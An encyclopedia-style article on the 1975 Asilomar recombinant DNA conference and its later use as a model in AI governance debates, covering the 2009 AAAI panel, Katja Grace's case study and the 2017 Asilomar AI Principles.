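# The "Asilomar moment" in debates about artificial intelligence

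## What happened at Asilomar in 1975 and how the name became shorthand

An "Asilomar moment" is a point at which researchers in a new field stop and agree on limits to their own work before continuing. The name comes from the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, where about 150 people attended the International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules from 24 to 27 February 1975. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Seven months before the conference, leading molecular biologists had called for a halt to certain experiments with it because they feared creating new diseases by accident. At Asilomar they agreed on the terms under which the work could resume.

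In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people have called for an Asilomar, said they were holding one, or rejected the comparison. The name can mean a pause, rules that scientists write for themselves, a meeting of invited experts, or a way to keep legislators out. Each meaning has some basis in what the biologists did, though the events took several years and the biologists disagreed throughout.

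### Berg's deferred experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, so that the virus could carry them into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to do the reverse and put the virus's genes into *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut and is used in laboratories everywhere. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, her instructor, the virologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, dates the call to 28 June and reports that Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

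Berg took the call badly. In *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Distillations podcast from the Science History Institute, Mertz recalls him asking who "this kook" was. He then asked colleagues, lawyers and philosophers he knew about the experiment, but could not convince himself that it carried no risk. He said he would have accepted the risk for himself but doubted he could accept it for the people who worked around him. So he put off inserting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Fredrickson dates this decision to the autumn of 1971, the podcast to December, and Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) to early 1972. Berg continued to splice DNA. According to Distillations magazine, he and his colleagues joined *E. coli* genes and a piece of a bacterial virus to the DNA of SV40 in 1972, but they did not let a living bacterium copy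 the result.

Berg also asked Pollack to help him arrange a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, attended it in January 1973 at Asilomar, a favourite spot of Stanford researchers. The organisers did not invite the press, and Fredrickson found no mention of recombinant DNA experiments in the published proceedings. The famous 1975 conference was the second at the site, so historians sometimes call the two meetings "Asilomar I" and "Asilomar II".

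### From the Gordon Conference letter to the 1974 moratorium

A simpler technique turned one laboratory's worry into a general one. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA, leaving loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Boyer and Cohen put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, where it multiplied.

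Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the participants who were still there took about half an hour to vote to send a letter to the US National Academy of Sciences. They also voted to make it public. Singer and Söll wrote that the technique might produce hybrid plasmids or viruses whose biological activity nobody could predict, and they asked the Academy to set up a committee.

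The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, and he met with six colleagues for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. By July, the resulting letter had eleven signatories, including Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment: making new plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. For experiments that would put animal DNA into bacteria, the signatories asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research,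 to consider setting up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

This voluntary halt, the 1974 moratorium, was narrow and had no legal force, and the scientists who called for it admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, Grace (2015) reports that researchers universally kept to it. Not all of them liked it. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments already under way and sent colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum arguing for even tighter limits. In London, the bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson read a version of the call for the moratorium in *Nature* that was missing a word, concluded that the Americans had banned his life's work, and wrote to the journal to complain of their pomposity.

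### Four days in February

Berg took suggestions for the guest list but drew up the final version himself. He invited scientists who were doing recombinant DNA research or thinking of doing it, along with experts on particular hazards. No organisation sent official representatives.

Published attendance figures range from 140 to 155, mainly because only some writers count the press. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, count 155 people, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The list that Fredrickson prints has a little over 140 names, plus sixteen journalists. Cobb (2025) writes of around 140 academic researchers, plus journalists and company scientists, in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, and of "some 150 people" in all in *Money and murder*. About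 140 is a fair figure for those who took part in the discussions, and about 150 for everyone in the room.

The journalists had agreed to file nothing until the conference ended. Once they were there, the scientists let them use tape recorders for their own notes but not for broadcast.

David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling the participants that they had until the last morning to reach a consensus, and that if they failed there was nobody else to turn to. Technical talks took up most of the next three days. Three working groups had to bring draft recommendations, with one group covering plasmids and bacterial viruses, another animal viruses, and the third the DNA of higher organisms.

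The plasmid group proposed a long, strict scheme for classifying experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, feared that it would become law. Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such restrictions, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. The animal-virus group took nearly the opposite position from the plasmid group, proposing in a single page that most experiments go ahead under existing rules for work on cancer viruses. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, attached a dissent saying that experiments with animal viruses should wait until someone had developed safer carriers for the DNA. The group accepted much of his position a day later.

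Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to get the meeting past this disagreement. He asked the waverers whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard. Then he led a session on designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. Some of the scientists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning.

On the Wednesday evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation to the scientists, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Alexander Capron, another law professor, told them that public bodies would insist on having a say. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron recalls warning them that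 if they did not take the lead, others who knew less and cared less about the research would step in. Fredrickson thinks the evening made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers stayed up until morning writing a provisional statement.

Berg had to finish by noon on Thursday. He preferred to reach agreement without formal votes, but Brenner proposed testing opinion on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands. Participants then argued over which experiments belonged in which class, and one man shouted that the organisers had prostituted his group's report. When the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole text. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Lederberg, Watson and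 Cohen.

### How the statement matched containment to risk

The organisers revised the text after the meeting, and *Science* published it on 6 June 1975 as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) base their recommendations on containment, which means keeping a hazardous organism inside the laboratory. Their two principles are that researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

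Containment could be physical, with hoods, filters and air locks, or biological. Biological containment meant using bacteria whose growth needs were too specific for them to survive in nature, and carriers for the DNA (plasmids or viruses) that could grow only in particular hosts. Each kind could partly make up for the other, so good evidence that a host was weak might justify a simpler laboratory. Researchers had to test a weakened organism rigorously before relying on it. The scheme had four levels.

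| Level | Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Known well, and small | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new type of organism, but no sign of greater power to cause disease or of a marked change in its ecology | The above, plus no pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
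| Moderate | A real chance of disease or ecological harm | The above, plus gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside, and weakened hosts and carriers |
| High | Possibly severe harm to staff or public | Air locks, changes of clothing, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

A biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of mouse DNA in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because the DNA of warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Once the biologist had completely characterised a piece of the mouse DNA, the requirements for that piece became lighter. Frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory if the biologist used the safest host and carrier available. Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to defer a few experiments that lay beyond all four levels. These involved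 DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of any culture able to make harmful products.

Much of the grading was guesswork. Fredrickson describes the working group on higher organisms as assigning containment conditions "arbitrarily", because the experiments needed to measure the risks were the ones whose safety was in doubt. Berg and colleagues conceded that the first estimates would be intuitive, so they proposed setting protection high at the start and adjusting it as knowledge improved. They noted that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they supposed.

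### The NIH Guidelines

On 28 February, the day after the meeting closed, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The committee spent the following year on a fuller version and took public comments on a draft. The NIH issued the result, the NIH Guidelines, in the summer of 1976. They bound the laboratories that the NIH funded, and others, according to Grace, followed them voluntarily.

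Public argument grew after the scientists had reached agreement. Fredrickson, the NIH director when the Guidelines were issued, describes half a decade of recriminations, with bills in Congress and the states, suits to stop the research, and local disputes such as the 1976 hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA. Meanwhile, the evidence increasingly favoured the researchers, and a 1977 conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, led scientists to dismiss the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* might become a dangerous gut pathogen. The rules were first substantially relaxed at the end of 1978, and Grace judges that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The idea of graded levels has lasted better. According to Rice News' *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*,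 part of the design of the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use comes from the 1975 statement.

### Ten features of the 1975 precedent

Later speakers have picked different items from this history, and it helps to have them in one place.

1. A pause came first. The scientists who called for it proposed, in the same letter, the meeting that would review it.
2. Leading practitioners of a small field called for the pause. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public that only "a very tiny number of people" did such work, which made it possible to keep it more or less under control.
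3. The participants discussed laboratory hazards and met them with graded containment. They worried about an infected worker or an escaped organism, and much less about anyone who meant harm.
4. The organisers excluded weapons and human genetic engineering. Grace describes both exclusions as explicit. Cobb adds that the Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with weapons already; it took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out. The Soviet Union had in fact just begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved.
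5. The organisers admitted journalists, under an embargo. Newspaper readers learned of the arguments only after the vote.
6. Lawyers warned of liability, on the evening before the scientists had to decide.
7. Some eminent scientists voted against the statement. Lederberg and Watson both already had Nobel Prizes.
8. A public funder made the rules binding. The scientists at Asilomar could recommend, but the NIH could withhold money.
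9. The NIH later relaxed the rules, as the authors of the 1975 statement had expected if the hazards proved smaller than they feared.
10. Commercial interest was already present. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, dates the patent application on the technique of Cohen and Boyer to 1974, the year in which both men signed the moratorium letter. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle came to Asilomar. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the meeting, and argues that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quick.

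### A place name becomes shorthand

One of the few non-scientists at the 1975 meeting writes, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that the name became "shorthand for the social responsibility of science". In *Money and murder*, Cobb calls it a byword for a scientific community that reached consensus on a difficult topic, and notes that people often cite it as proof that science can manage without outside control. Given the NIH's role, Asilomar is an odd symbol of self-governance, in which researchers set and keep the rules for their own field without legislation.

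By 2010 people were using the name outside biology. Peterson remarks that the conference was being proposed as a model for research in emerging fields, citing a *Wired* report from March of that year on geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Researchers in that field had met at Asilomar itself to discuss how to govern their experiments. The headline said that climate hackers wanted to write their own rules, so the sceptical reading of 1975 had spread along with the admiring one. The biologists' main safeguard was harder to transfer, because it depended on containing experiments and nobody can contain a test in the open atmosphere.

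Five years later biologists used the name again in discussing gene editing with CRISPR–Cas9, a new tool that lets researchers cut DNA at a chosen place. In January 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined a small group in Napa, California, to discuss what the tool might mean for human beings, and in March the group urged scientists not to attempt heritable changes in patients while a wider discussion went on. *Trust in Science*, a study of that episode, points out that Baltimore and his co-authors called Asilomar the "original discussions" of the issues, and so presented the CRISPR debate as a direct continuation of the one in 1975.

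The link between Asilomar and the Napa group is not very direct, since human genetic engineering was one of two subjects that the organisers kept off the programme in 1975. The Napa group could still adopt Asilomar's approach, in which respected scientists asked their colleagues to hold back for a time, and two of the same people took part. *Governing with public engagement*, an article on human genome editing, observes that Berg, Baltimore and others trace the governance of the field back to Asilomar partly to present its history, and so their own conduct, as a case of scientists taking responsibility in advance.

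Victor McElheny, who had reported on the 1975 meeting for the *New York Times*, drew a different lesson from it. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, McElheny (2015) recalls a precarious time for the life sciences and hopes that irrationality will not derail the debate on gene editing. He treats the precedent as a warning that alarm can harm research. The "1st" in the title implies that there can be other Asilomar moments.

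Later in 2015, *After Asilomar*, an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part, said that no scientific controversy was complete any longer without calls for an "Asilomar-like" conference. Its examples were AI, autonomous weapons, geoengineering and gene editing. The article also gave the short version of 1975 that such calls tend to rest on, in which some 140 scientists met, agreed to voluntary restrictions, calmed the public and in effect avoided government intervention. The last two claims don't fit well with Fredrickson's account, because the angriest public disputes came after the meeting and a federal agency made the restrictions conditions of funding.

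### Three memories of 1975

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, has studied these uses of the meeting more closely than most. His essay "Invoking Asilomar" appeared in *Science* on 30 January 2025. "Invocation" is a convenient word for any use of the 1975 meeting as a model, precedent, credential or warning in a discussion of another technology. Campos told Michigan Public that Asilomar has become "this mythical sort of event" and that people invoke it in all sorts of ways. Cernea Clark records that he sorted these invocations into three competing memories when he opened the anniversary summit he helped to organise in February 2025.

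People who remember Asilomar as a model of self-governance and ethical responsibility can point to the moratorium. Scientists in a fiercely competitive field put off experiments they badly wanted to do, on evidence they themselves called thin, and by Grace's account nobody violated the moratorium. Admirers can also point to rules the meeting produced within four days. Hurlbut, a critic of this memory, agrees in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that its influence comes more from the approach to self-regulation than from any particular rule.

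Others saw the meeting as a needless burden that cast doubt on good science and disrupted it. Watson held this view before the conference ended, and Cobb describes him heckling that nobody could even measure the risks. The hazards the participants listed never appeared, and within about two years the Falmouth conference had ruled out one of the worst. Fredrickson rejects this as evidence because nobody could have known it in February 1975. That is a fair defence of the participants, but it does not answer critics who ask whether the precautions were worth the burden. Critics can also point to the plasmid group's report, which already contained estimates of how unlikely the laboratory strain was to become dangerous. By Fredrickson's account, the debate moved too fast for anyone to take them in.

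The third memory is of an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape oversight, a charge that dates from the meeting itself. On the Wednesday morning participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group that included working molecular biologists, who wrote that they did not believe their own profession could regulate the research wisely by itself. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The later history of the NIH Guidelines weakens the charge somewhat, since the scientists ended up with binding rules and a public review of the draft. But Berg later wrote, in a passage that *Trust in Science* quotes, that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

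## AI researchers take up the comparison, 2009 to 2016

AI researchers first took up the comparison by meeting where the biologists had met. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs, and has a photograph of 19 of them at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. According to AAAI, the panel would consider the value of guidelines for research and of policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave, which left room for rules like the biologists'.

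That August, the chairs explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for its symbolism. They shared the biologists' goal of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975. But "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met during a moratorium, while a new technique was spreading fast, whereas AI had progressed steadily for years at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the urgency came from non-experts, who had read about a coming "singularity" in which machines would design ever more intelligent machines and leave people behind.

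A month earlier, The New York Times had given the symbolism more weight. Its article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) says that the organisers had "purposefully evoked" the 1975 meeting, and that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. It mentions that some work might move to a high-security laboratory, which is similar to the biologists' idea of containment. The AI researchers had met in private, but the article also quotes Berg advising scientists to engage the public before the two sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

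The panel proposed no limits on research. The first of its three subgroups, on long-term outcomes, was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a singularity or any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were, though its members also wanted more research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The subgroup on shorter-term problems was more worried about privacy and about criminals or hostile governments building malicious software that learns about its victims. The third subgroup discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system does harm, and what it would mean for machines to express feelings they do not have. Like the biologists, the panel's members were leading researchers examining their own field, but they reached almost the opposite conclusion about urgency.

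In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard put the panel's advice on outreach first among the "calming voices" he objected to. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the long-running Stanford University project of that name back to the panel. Grosz's 2015 slides, which have the same title, give the panel's other name as "the AAAI Asilomar Study". The place name remained in use even though the chairs had limited the comparison to a shared sense of responsibility and a readable report.

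### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Horvitz and Selman also helped to organise the next large meeting, which the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute is a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. The organising committee also included the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the media out, and nobody could share a speaker's words without permission. These rules were stricter than the embargo of 1975.

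An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI beneficial to society as well as more capable. Ju (2015) reports that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write it. The letter names the 2008–09 panel as a forerunner and does not mention the biologists.

In the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman describes the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975, a stronger comparison than he and Horvitz had made at the time. He recalls that the panel felt no great urgency, and reports that many AI researchers have since changed their minds because machines are starting to see and hear. He then explains why the biologists' solution would not work for AI. Recombinant DNA experiments put researchers and the population at immediate risk, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments did much to reduce that risk. Selman thinks AI researchers might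 agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the technologies used to build them. Face recognition already exists, and self-driving cars need the same kind of autonomy as drones. He prefers to build safeguards into the systems themselves, such as provable constraints on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

Russell probably cited 1975 at the same meeting, for the opposite purpose. His talk on the first morning shares its title, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, with a set of slides in which he replies to several common ways of dismissing worries about AI. He answers "You can't control research" with the 1975 meeting and its "self-imposed restrictions". He also cites a ban by the US Food and Drug Administration on heritable changes to human beings, federal oversight of synthetic biology, and a culture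 of risk analysis. His argument depends on only one fact from 1975, that scientists in a competitive field held back, and the record supports it. On his next slide, he says that the aim is to let AI research continue by making sure its results are beneficial, and that AI researchers should treat this as part of their field, as fusion researchers treat containment.

### Grace's six criteria

Katja Grace was also in San Juan. Her case study of the 1975 meeting, dated July 2015, is the most detailed early comparison with AI, and she wrote it to answer a practical question. Work on AI safety looked unpromising to many people, so Grace wanted to know whether efforts that looked equally unpromising had ever succeeded. After talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, she settled on six features that make success seem unlikely:

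- **Novelty:** the feared event is unlike earlier problems.
- **Low scientific concern:** highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
- **Complex prediction:** the reasoning behind the forecast is complicated.
- **Specific solution:** the response is of little use if the danger is not real.
- **Low feedback:** people get few chances to learn whether their efforts are working.
- **Early action:** work begins fifteen years or more before the expected event.

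If the biologists had faced the same difficulties and still succeeded, there would be less reason to dismiss AI safety as hopeless. Grace relied heavily on Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy, and she interviewed Berg, Baltimore and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not at the meeting but had worked in the field since about that time.

She found that the two cases partly matched in novelty. Laboratories would be making organisms that had never existed, and these might be dangerous more often than natural ones. But biologists already knew that mutants tend to be feeble, and species carried from one continent to another had caused similar disruption. Gloves and quarantine would still be useful. She judged AI more novel because people were imagining total unemployment or government by non-humans, which no familiar policy deals with.

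Scientific concern was much higher in 1975. Three of the five organisers went on to win Nobel Prizes, Baltimore later the same year. In AI, Grace wrote, researchers were rarely the people leading action on risk, and experts' public positions seemed more mixed. She does note the eminent opponents in 1975, although she wrongly makes Cohen a Nobel laureate. (A different Stanley Cohen shared the 1986 prize in medicine.)

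Grace calls both debates speculative and could not say which prediction was more complex. Biologists in 1975 had no body of past cases to generalise from, so they argued from first principles and imagined scenarios. Bernard Davis of Harvard reasoned that new recombinants would be at a disadvantage in nature, because otherwise they would already be widespread. Curtiss worried that gut bacteria able to digest cellulose would deprive people of roughage and cause bowel disease. Judging such arguments required knowledge of virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, and few participants knew all three.

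The biologists' solution was fairly specific to the danger they feared. The moratorium held up promising research and would have achieved nothing if the danger was imaginary. Better laboratory practice was useful either way, because the new technique had attracted biochemists who were used to sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and pouring cultures down the sink. Grace found AI safety work hard to compare on this point, since some of it, such as basic research on decision theory, would be valuable even if the risk weren't real, and some would not.

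Feedback was scarce for both recombinant DNA and AI. An escaped microbe cannot be recaptured, and a single bad mistake might do too much harm. People can sometimes learn from a related measure instead, as climate scientists can track carbon dioxide without waiting for an ocean current to stop. Grace found no strong example of such a measure for either field.

The comparison is weakest on early action. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered talk of the distant future, but it was about benefits. As far as Grace could tell, every category in the 1975 statement, including the deferred experiments, covered work that scientists could already do. The plasmid group's appeal for a treaty against military uses comes closest to being an exception, but the organisers had excluded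 that subject. Grace also found no sign of earlier preparation, and Baltimore said the technique had taken him completely by surprise.

The two clear mismatches, in scientific concern and early action, matter a great deal for Grace's question. Eminent scientists led the biologists' effort, and the biologists thought the danger was immediate. Both must have made it easier to get colleagues to stop, so the biologists' success is weak evidence about whether people can prepare for a distant danger that most experts discount. The mismatches also depend on the state of AI in 2015. They would shrink if the danger came closer or more researchers began to worry, as Selman said some already had.

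### Whether the 1975 meeting worked

The biologists achieved most of their immediate aims, but the weakened bacteria they developed were less safe than they looked. Church told Grace that he and others had recently repeated some of the early tests and found that the weakened strains could survive on the contents of wild *E. coli* cells that had burst.

The larger aim was to prevent harm, but there turned out to be almost none to prevent. Grace does not consider this simply a mistaken prediction. Berg told her that the members of his committee mostly thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions. She leaves open whether the scientists should have known better, because biologists today disagree.

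Grace then asks what would have happened if the danger had been real, and she works through two cases. In the first, the scientists see just what they saw in 1975 and take the same precautions, but some of the organisms are deadly. In her example, organisms escape about once a month and the rules halve the chance of an escape. This would halve the problem if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month. Grace concludes that the 1975 rules would have helped somewhat, but that nobody knows whether they would have helped enough.

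In the second case, the scientists look more closely and the danger seems much worse. They could have moved many experiments into a stricter class, but the only step beyond the top class was to defer the work, and they might have had to stop much of the field. Grace doubts that they would have done so on a shared sense of moderate risk without strong evidence. Many of them wanted to get on with their experiments and keep outside regulators away, and a sizeable minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists readily saw the hazards in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, admitted that he would probably have found an excuse too if he had been using the technique himself.

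This second case is more relevant to anyone who wants an Asilomar for AI because they believe the technology could be catastrophic. The biologists showed that they could pause for some months and then continue under rules, but they never had to decide whether to give up a large part of their science.

Grace lists avoided regulation as one of the meeting's side effects. The scientists preferred the NIH Guidelines to a law because they had largely designed the rules themselves, and because the NIH could relax them quickly. She adds that whether this was good for society depends on who ought to regulate research. Her notes also contain a different explanation for why Congress never acted, from a 2011 interview with Berg. He says Congress was on course to prohibit the research until the biotechnology company Genentech was founded and first sold shares, which showed how much money was at stake.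 Then, he says, "the whole thing disappeared". If Berg is right, the scientists' good conduct was only part of the reason they escaped legislation, and perhaps the smaller part.

Both organisers Grace interviewed, Berg and Baltimore, doubted that others could copy their meeting widely. They thought it had worked because they kept it to scientific questions. Similar conferences on embryonic stem cells had failed because the participants disagreed about when life begins, which no experiment can settle. Baltimore suggested that a better candidate was the question of which research on viruses, influenza in particular, is too dangerous to publish. By this standard, the scientific parts of the AAAI panel's agenda, such as verifying what a system will do, would have suited an Asilomar, but the question of who should be liable for a system's mistakes would not.

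Grace also identified conditions that led people to follow the rules. Baltimore estimated that the NIH supplied more than 90 per cent of research money at the time, and even some private funders insisted on its rules. Companies were free to ignore the Guidelines but followed them more strictly than most universities did. Berg attributed this to the risk that people living near their plants would picket them. He also valued the presence of journalists at Asilomar because it meant nobody could call the conference "a secretive meeting of scientists". The AI researchers had no dominant public funder, and no reporters attended their two meetings. Selman's slides describe unprecedented commercial interest in AI from Google, Facebook and Baidu.

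### The comparison in shorter form

Grace's conclusion is less careful than her analysis. She writes that in many regards the 1975 meeting "seems closely analogous" to current work on AI safety, and she repeats the two main exceptions. But she leaves out that she had found AI the more novel problem and that she had been unable to compare the two cases properly on specificity and feedback. Someone who read only the conclusion would think the match was closer than her six verdicts show.

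Other writers were making broader comparisons by then. Eden (2016) defended the debate about AI risk against people who dismissed it as fantasy, in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He knew the arguments on both sides, having co-edited the book in which the AAAI panel's sceptical interim report reappeared in 2012. He concluded, among other things, that the risk of AI is "essentially like the risk of any powerful technology". That is a useful reply to people who dismiss the subject, but it passes over the differences that Selman and Grace had identified a year earlier. One was that AI researchers had nothing they could contain as the biologists had contained their bacteria.

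## The 2017 Asilomar conference on AI and the later life of its principles

The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference on AI at Asilomar in January 2017. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), researchers whom the institute had funded met for two days, and then a wider group spent two and a half days on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), law and ethics. The attendance list has a little over 150 names, about as many people as attended the 1975 conference. It includes Shane Legg of DeepMind, Elon Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI.

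The organisers described their purpose without mentioning the biologists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they wanted "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". In the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they recall a sense of shared mission and write that a major change is coming, and that the people taking part in it have "a huge responsibility and opportunity to shape it for the best". They hoped their principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

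Although the organisers did not say they were repeating the 1975 meeting, they probably chose Asilomar with it in mind. Horvitz and Selman, who had explained the symbolism of Asilomar in 2009, both sat on the seven-member organising committee, and the programme lists each as a co-chair of the AAAI panel. Grace, who had written the case study of the 1975 meeting, gave a talk at the workshop. If the organisers did have the biologists in mind, they seem to have meant what Horvitz and Selman had meant in 2009, that people who build a technology share responsibility for what it does.

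Journalists compared the 2017 conference to the 1975 meeting at Asilomar. Cade Metz, in *Wired*, began with the geneticists who had met there "to decide if their work would bring about the end of the world", then introduced another group of scientists at the same place with a similar problem. GeekWire also noted that the biotechnology meeting had taken place there. Metz's version makes the two meetings sound more alike than they were. The biologists feared laboratory accidents and met during a moratorium, whereas nobody at the 2017 conference had paused any research.

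### How the organisers drafted the 23 principles

The organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and listed the opinions they found on how to manage it. They looked for overlaps, cut the list down to a draft set of principles, and surveyed the attendees before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed a revised draft. They added several principles, improved others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked everyone how far they supported each version. The final list had 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants.

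The 1975 statement would also have met the 90 per cent threshold, since only four or five people voted against it. But the biologists had to decide what each kind of experiment required before anyone could go back to work. The organisers in 2017 could drop any principle that fell short of the threshold, which favoured wording that hardly anyone objected to.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides the conference's 23 principles into three groups. The five under "Research Issues" concern the aims and funding of research and how developers should treat one another. The thirteen under "Ethics and Values" cover matters such as safety, privacy, shared prosperity, human control and autonomous weapons. The five under "Longer-term Issues" concern AI that might equal or surpass people.

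Some of the principles are fairly concrete. Under "Failure Transparency", people should be able to find out why an AI system has caused harm. Under "Race Avoidance", teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The principle closest to the biologists' containment is "Recursive Self-Improvement", which requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly increase their quality or number. Unlike the biologists' scheme, it does not list the measures. It also does not specify who decides when a system needs them or what to do if none of them works.

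People could also support the same principle for different reasons. "Capability Caution" says that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts disagree. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one, but told the institute it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville liked it because he thought AI safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

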